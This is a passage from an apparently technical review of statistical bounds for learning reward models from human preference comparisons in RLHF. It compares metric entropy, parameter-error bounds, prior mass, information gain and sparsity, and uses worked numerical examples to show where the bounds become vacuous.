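A common defence of these theorems is that they are meant to show which factors matter and which algorithms are better, not to calculate sample sizes. This defence is reasonable for some conclusions, and the best evidence for it comes from results that do not use a covering number. For instance, the exact formula for the suboptimality gap under a KL penalty holds for any fitted reward, however the learner found it, so the gap depends on the square of the reward error regardless of the size of the reward class. The example in which a single misleading comparison ruins plain maximum likelihood is equally secure, as is the finding that lopsided comparisons carry less information about rewards.

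Comparisons between algorithms are less reliable. If two upper bounds both contain $\log N$, it cancels in their ratio. But when both bounds are vacuous, the smaller one does not show that its algorithm is better, because a vacuous upper bound does not show that the other algorithm performs badly. The comparison holds only if some much smaller measure of complexity could replace $\log N$ in both proofs.

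The coverage coefficient $D^2$ can also make the bounds uninformative. If a network can change the reward of one response without changing the others, $D^2$ is at least one over the probability of that response, as it is for a tabular reward class. For long texts this is extremely large. In theory, two-stage sampling has the advantage that coverage affects only the first batch, but this has no practical meaning for the full class of networks. The advantage may still hold if training finds only functions that behave more like linear ones.

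The bounds are least informative for ranking model classes. Lamb and colleagues found that LoRA-GT had a tighter guarantee than standard adapters in every case, but on their largest dataset its measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher, so choosing by the bound would have meant picking the less accurate judge there.

The size of $\log N$ also matters when an algorithm uses it as a setting. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhan and colleagues keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within about $\log N$ of the maximum. For 7 billion 16-bit weights, that margin is about 78 billion. With 26 million comparisons and rewards between 0 and 5, the log-likelihoods of any two functions differ by at most 130 million, so the algorithm would keep every function and the data would have no effect. KL-PCB, which subtracts a penalty $\beta D(x,a)$ from rewards between 0 and 1, would use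 $\beta\approx357$ with 26 million ratings. A developer could instead choose a smaller $\beta$ by experiment. This would still penalize poorly covered responses more, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

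## Which other complexity measures can give tighter bounds?

Three measures can be much smaller than the metric entropy of a reward class: the prior probability near the true reward, the information gain of a kernel, and the number of features that matter. All three rely on extra knowledge about the reward, whereas chaining and local entropy refine how a proof uses covers. Another approach bounds the error in the reward model's parameters without measuring the class, but it fails when there are fewer comparisons than parameters.

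### Bounding the parameters instead

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a bound containing the complexity of the reward class is meaningless when nobody knows that complexity. They also object to the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, which a developer cannot compute when deciding which comparisons to collect because it involves the unknown true reward and a supremum over the class.

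The coverage coefficient does have this problem. But the complexity of the class is not really unknown here, because the paper's own assumptions bound it. The reward has $d$ parameters in a ball of radius $\rho$, and its gradient with respect to them has length at most $b_1$. Two rewards therefore differ by at most $b_1$ times the distance between their parameters, and the volume argument for linear rewards gives

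$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le d\log\Big(1+\frac{2b_1\rho}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

To avoid using this number, Chen and colleagues look at how strongly the data depend on each parameter. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the reward difference in comparison $i$. For linear rewards it is the difference between the two feature vectors. The average outer product is

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^\top,$$

and $\alpha$ is its smallest eigenvalue. If $\alpha>0$ and the reward is linear, the maximum-likelihood parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy

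$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\le\kappa^2\,\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}n.$$

The left side is the mean squared error in reward differences over the dataset, so the parameter error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. For the earlier class, with 1,000 features and rewards from 0 to 5, the bound is about 2.6 at ten million comparisons. The bound from the bracketing argument was 87 with the same factor of $\kappa^2$, although it also applies to new comparisons. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan had already proved this rate for linear rewards, apart from a regularisation term that the analyst can make negligible.

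For nonlinear rewards, the earlier analysis left an error that did not vanish with more data. Chen and colleagues show that it can vanish, because the term that causes it multiplies second derivatives by noise that averages to zero. They assume realisability, bounded first and second derivatives, a limit on how fast the second derivatives change, and $\alpha>0$.

These conditions are much stricter than they look. The proof ends in a quadratic inequality that holds if the error is either small or very large. The theorem rules out a very large error by requiring a small parameter ball. Substituting the theorem's constants shows that the ball's radius $\rho$ must be below $b_1/(2c_1d^2)$, where $c_1$ bounds each second derivative. With $d=84$ parameters and $b_1=c_1$, this limit is 0.00007, so the learner has to know the parameters almost exactly before seeing any data.

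A further theorem evaluates $\Sigma$ at the learned parameters, which makes it computable for nonlinear rewards. But its constant contains $1/\sqrt\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is at most the average eigenvalue, which is at most $4b_1^2/d$. The resulting bound on the root-mean-square error is therefore at least

$$\kappa\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d/\delta)}n},$$

which is of order $d/\sqrt n$, not $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 84 parameters, 150 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, it is vacuous whatever the range of the reward.

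### Fewer comparisons than parameters

Each comparison adds a rank-one matrix to the sum, so $\Sigma$ has rank at most $n$. If $n<d$, the comparisons give no first-order information about at least one direction in parameter space, and $\alpha=0$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is then vacuous. A reward model with 7 billion trained weights would need at least 7 billion comparisons for $\alpha$ to be positive. The 26 million comparisons that Liu and colleagues used can give first-order information about at most 0.4% of the independent directions.

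Collecting more comparisons does not always help. If the network adds an adjustable constant to every reward, that constant cancels in every comparison, so $\alpha=0$ for any $n$. Low-rank adapters have a similar problem because multiplying $U$ by an invertible matrix and $V$ by its inverse transpose leaves $UV^\top$ unchanged. For 64 adapted matrices of rank 8, this creates 4,096 directions in which the parameters can change without affecting any comparison.

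Changing the parameters along redundant directions does not affect which response the model ranks higher, so there is no reason to estimate those directions. A cover ignores them because it measures distance between functions.

An unseen direction can also matter. Chen and colleagues give an example with four responses, where the data never test the feature that makes the fourth response the best, so a pessimistic learner gives that response probability 0. If the same feature had made the response the worst, the learner would have been right to avoid it, even though $\alpha$ would still have been zero. A positive $\alpha$ is therefore sufficient for learning a good policy but not necessary.

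$\alpha$ seems more useful as a guide to collecting data. Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward model for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, on 100 comparisons and then added 50 more. Adding random comparisons raised the model's accuracy on the full set of 10,000 from 73% to 77%. Adding comparisons that increased the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%, and a policy trained on that reward model came closer to one trained on the true reward. The experiment started with more comparisons than parameters, so it does not show whether the method works for large networks.

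### Prior mass near the true reward

Metric entropy gives every function in the cover equal weight. Suppose instead that the learner chooses a prior distribution $P$ over the reward class before seeing the data. The cost of learning then depends on how much probability the prior puts near the truth:

$$m(\varepsilon)=-\log P\big(\{r:\|r-r^*\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}\big).$$

A uniform prior over a smallest $\varepsilon$-cover makes $m(\varepsilon)$ at most $\log N(\varepsilon)$, because at least one function in the cover is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$. But no prior does much better for every possible $r^*$. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the $M(2\varepsilon)$ members of a largest $2\varepsilon$-packing do not overlap, so at least one ball has prior probability at most $1/M(2\varepsilon)$. If $r^*$ is at the centre of that ball, $m(\varepsilon)$ is at least $\log M(2\varepsilon)$.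 A prior can therefore help only if it favours functions close to $r^*$.

For example, a developer might expect the 4,096 weights of a linear head to be within 0.01 of those from an earlier reward model. If the prior is uniform over that ball and the true weights are not too close to its edge, a ball of radius 0.001 around them has prior mass $(0.1)^{4096}$. Then $m(0.001)$ is about 9,400, while the metric entropy of the full class is between 28,000 and 31,000. If the developer is wrong, this prior gives the true weights no probability. Mixing this prior equally with a uniform prior over the whole class protects against that, and adds only $\log2\approx0.7$ to $m$ when the developer is right.

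PAC-Bayes bounds use the same idea for a learner that draws its function at random from a distribution $Q$ chosen after seeing the data. The bound depends on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, where $P$ is the prior. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to the $\varepsilon$-ball around $r^*$, this divergence equals $m(\varepsilon)$. The developer can compute the divergence for a chosen $P$ and $Q$, but cannot compute $m(\varepsilon)$ because it depends on the unknown $r^*$. Compression bounds correspond to a prior that gives more weight to functions with short descriptions.

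*VRM* (2026) proves a PAC-Bayes bound on how often a reward model picks the wrong response in a pair. Its model first infers hidden variables from the prompt and response, and training can reduce the KL penalty for them. For trained policies, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the sampling error by a multiple of

$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{2n}},$$

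where $n$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of responses sampled for each. More responses to the same prompts shrink only the $1/\sqrt K$ part, so the error cannot approach zero without more prompts.

### Sampling from the posterior

Prior mass also appears in regret bounds for Thompson sampling. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, draw two reward functions in each round, let each pick its favourite response, and ask a person to compare them. Leaving out a factor exponential in the reward range, the regret is of order

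$$\sqrt{c\,T\,m(1/T)}.$$

The decoupling coefficient $c$ measures how hard it is to explore, much as the eluder dimension does for UCB algorithms. For linear rewards, $c$ is the dimension $d$, and a uniform prior over $N$ such reward functions gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT\log N}$.

The learner also has to favour reward functions that give some response a high reward. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows why, using an example with two responses and a uniform prior over $N$ functions. All the functions give the first response a reward of 0.5. The true function gives the second response 1, and the others give it less than 0.5. Ordinary posterior sampling tries the second response with probability $1/N$ in each round, and learns nothing from trying the first. With $N=1{,}000$, the expected regret after 1,000 rounds is at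 least 180, even though $\log N$ is only 6.9. Adding a bonus for optimistic functions reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$.

This protection may matter less in typical problems. In simulations by Li and colleagues with up to 15 features, their algorithm had much lower regret than several UCB methods, and it performed well even without the bonus.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose policies based on the sum of the expected reward and the information expected from the comparison. In the one-step case their regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log K(1/T)}$, where $K$ is a covering number in a distance between log-probabilities, with no separate eluder dimension. However, they average the regret over a known prior and assume that the posterior concentrates on the truth. The bound also adds an unspecified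 constant $T_0$, which could be large enough to include the regret from early exploration. For linear rewards they report a rate of $\sqrt{dT}$, better than the usual $d\sqrt T$, but only by leaving out a covering number that may depend on $d$.

### Information gain and effective dimension

For kernel rewards, the important question is how many directions the comparisons can distinguish. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, start from a kernel that measures the similarity of two comparisons, which for linear rewards is the inner product of their feature differences. Let $\mathbb K_T$ be the matrix of similarities among $T$ comparisons. The maximum information gain is

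$$\Gamma(T)=\max\ \tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\lambda^{-1}\mathbb K_T\big),$$

where the maximum is over all possible sets of $T$ comparisons and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant. An eigenvalue $s$ of the matrix contributes $\tfrac12\log(1+s/\lambda)$, so directions that the data never touch contribute nothing. This makes the measure useful where $\alpha$ is zero. If all the feature differences have length at most 1 and lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, the information gain from 26 million comparisons at $\lambda=1$ is at most 2,700, however many weights the model has.

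Kayal and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons among a fixed set $X$ of responses has a regret of order

$$\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T\,\log(|X|/\delta)},$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. Their algorithm works in at most six rounds for a million comparisons. Within a round it repeatedly queries the pair whose preference is most uncertain, and at the end it discards responses that are unlikely to be the best. Later comparisons are therefore between responses of similar quality, which removes $\kappa$ from the leading term. The choice of pairs within a round does not depend on the answers in that round, so the proof can use narrower confidence intervals.

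For linear rewards, $\Gamma(T)$ is of order $d\log T$, about the same as the eluder dimension, so the improvement comes from replacing the metric entropy with $\log|X|$. With 4,096 features, a million comparisons and a fixed list of 1,000 responses, the metric entropy bound at radius $1/T$ is about 59,000, while $\log|X|$ is 6.9. This lowers the regret bound by a factor of roughly 90. In principle the bound also improves for text, because the logarithm of the number of 100-token responses is only about 1,100. But the algorithm would have to search all of those responses for the most uncertain pair.

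Matérn kernels, which produce functions of limited smoothness $\nu$, have an information gain of order $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs. With four inputs and $\nu=1.5$, an earlier bound of order $\Gamma\kappa^2\sqrt T$ grows faster than $T$, so it is vacuous. The new bound grows as $T^{0.79}$, which bounds the average regret after a million rounds at about 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding sample complexity is $\epsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$, which matches a lower bound for ratings. Kayal and colleagues call this comparison informal because the lower bound assumes Gaussian noise.

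In tests on synthetic functions and on Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants with 32 features each, the algorithm had lower average regret over 60 runs than the method behind the earlier bound.

All of this requires a known kernel and a known limit on the norm of the true reward. Neural dueling bandits get the kernel from a network by using the gradients at its initial weights as features. Their effective dimension $\tilde d$ is a similar log-determinant. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) improves their regret bound from order $\kappa\tilde d\sqrt T$ to $\tilde d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which is about 12 times smaller at $\kappa=150$. According to *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025), $\tilde d$ is usually larger for comparisons than for ratings.

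The proofs hold only for extremely wide networks. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), for instance, requires the width to grow polynomially with the number of comparisons and other quantities. At that width, the features barely change during training and the network behaves like a linear model. The bounds therefore give little information about networks that learn new features from preference data.

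### Sparse rewards

A reward might depend on only $k$ of the $d$ available features without anyone knowing which ones. There are at most $(ed/k)^k$ ways to choose $k$ features, and each choice leaves a $k$-dimensional linear class to cover. Therefore

$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le k\log\frac{ed}k+k\log\Big(1+\frac2\varepsilon\Big)$$

when features and weights have length at most 1. With 2,048 features, 92 of them relevant, and a radius of 0.001, this is about 1,080, compared with 15,600 for the full class. So a covering number can take advantage of sparsity too, but only if the developer restricts the class in advance.

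Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best possible squared error in reward differences over the dataset is of order

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}n,$$

instead of $d/n$, when the data vary in every direction. In the same example, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 285, a seventh of $d$. Their lower bound depends on the rank of $\Sigma$ and not directly on $d$, so features that never vary do not make the problem harder.

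The estimator that reaches this rate requires $k$ as an input and must search every set of $k$ features, more than $10^{160}$ sets here. A practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the log-loss, which pushes many weights to zero. It does not need $k$, but in general its error bound falls only at the rate $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

To get the $k\log d/n$ bound, Yao and colleagues assume that $v^\top\Sigma v$ is not close to zero for any unit weight vector $v$ concentrated on at most $k$ features. This assumption is weaker than requiring $\alpha>0$ and can hold with fewer comparisons than features. It also lets them bound the error in the weights, which limits the reward error on responses outside the dataset.

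In tests with a linear head trained on 2,048 frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. The improvement was 0.9% when the whole network was trained and only the last layer was penalised. On one dataset, the fitted head used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. The number of relevant features had not levelled off, so the true reward may be only approximately sparse.

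With reward differences between −1 and 1, the upper bound for the exhaustive search still has a factor of about 1,280 in front of $k\log(d/k)/n$. For 92 relevant features, the bound becomes better than guessing at about 370,000 comparisons, far more than the experiments with frozen features used. The sparsity assumption also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the features leaves the full linear class and its covering number unchanged, but a reward that used 92 features before the rotation will usually depend on all 2,048 afterwards.

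### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Needed in advance | Computable from data? | Remaining looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric entropy | The reward class and its sensitivity to parameters | An upper bound follows from the class alone | Gives equal weight to functions far from the truth |
| Parameter error | Derivative bounds; for nonlinear rewards, a very small parameter ball | Yes, given those bounds, but $\alpha=0$ if $n<d$ | $\kappa^2$, and at least an extra $\sqrt d$ in the computable nonlinear version |
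| Prior mass | A prior that favours rewards near the truth | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ is; mass near the true reward is not | No gain for the least favourable truth; online bounds add a decoupling coefficient |
| Information gain | A kernel and a limit on the reward's norm | Yes for the comparisons collected; theory bounds the maximum | $\log\lvert X\rvert$; neural versions need very wide networks |
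| Sparsity | Features in which few weights matter; $k$ only for exhaustive search | The fitted $k$ is, but it can change with $n$ | Large constants, and a slow rate without the condition on $\Sigma$ |
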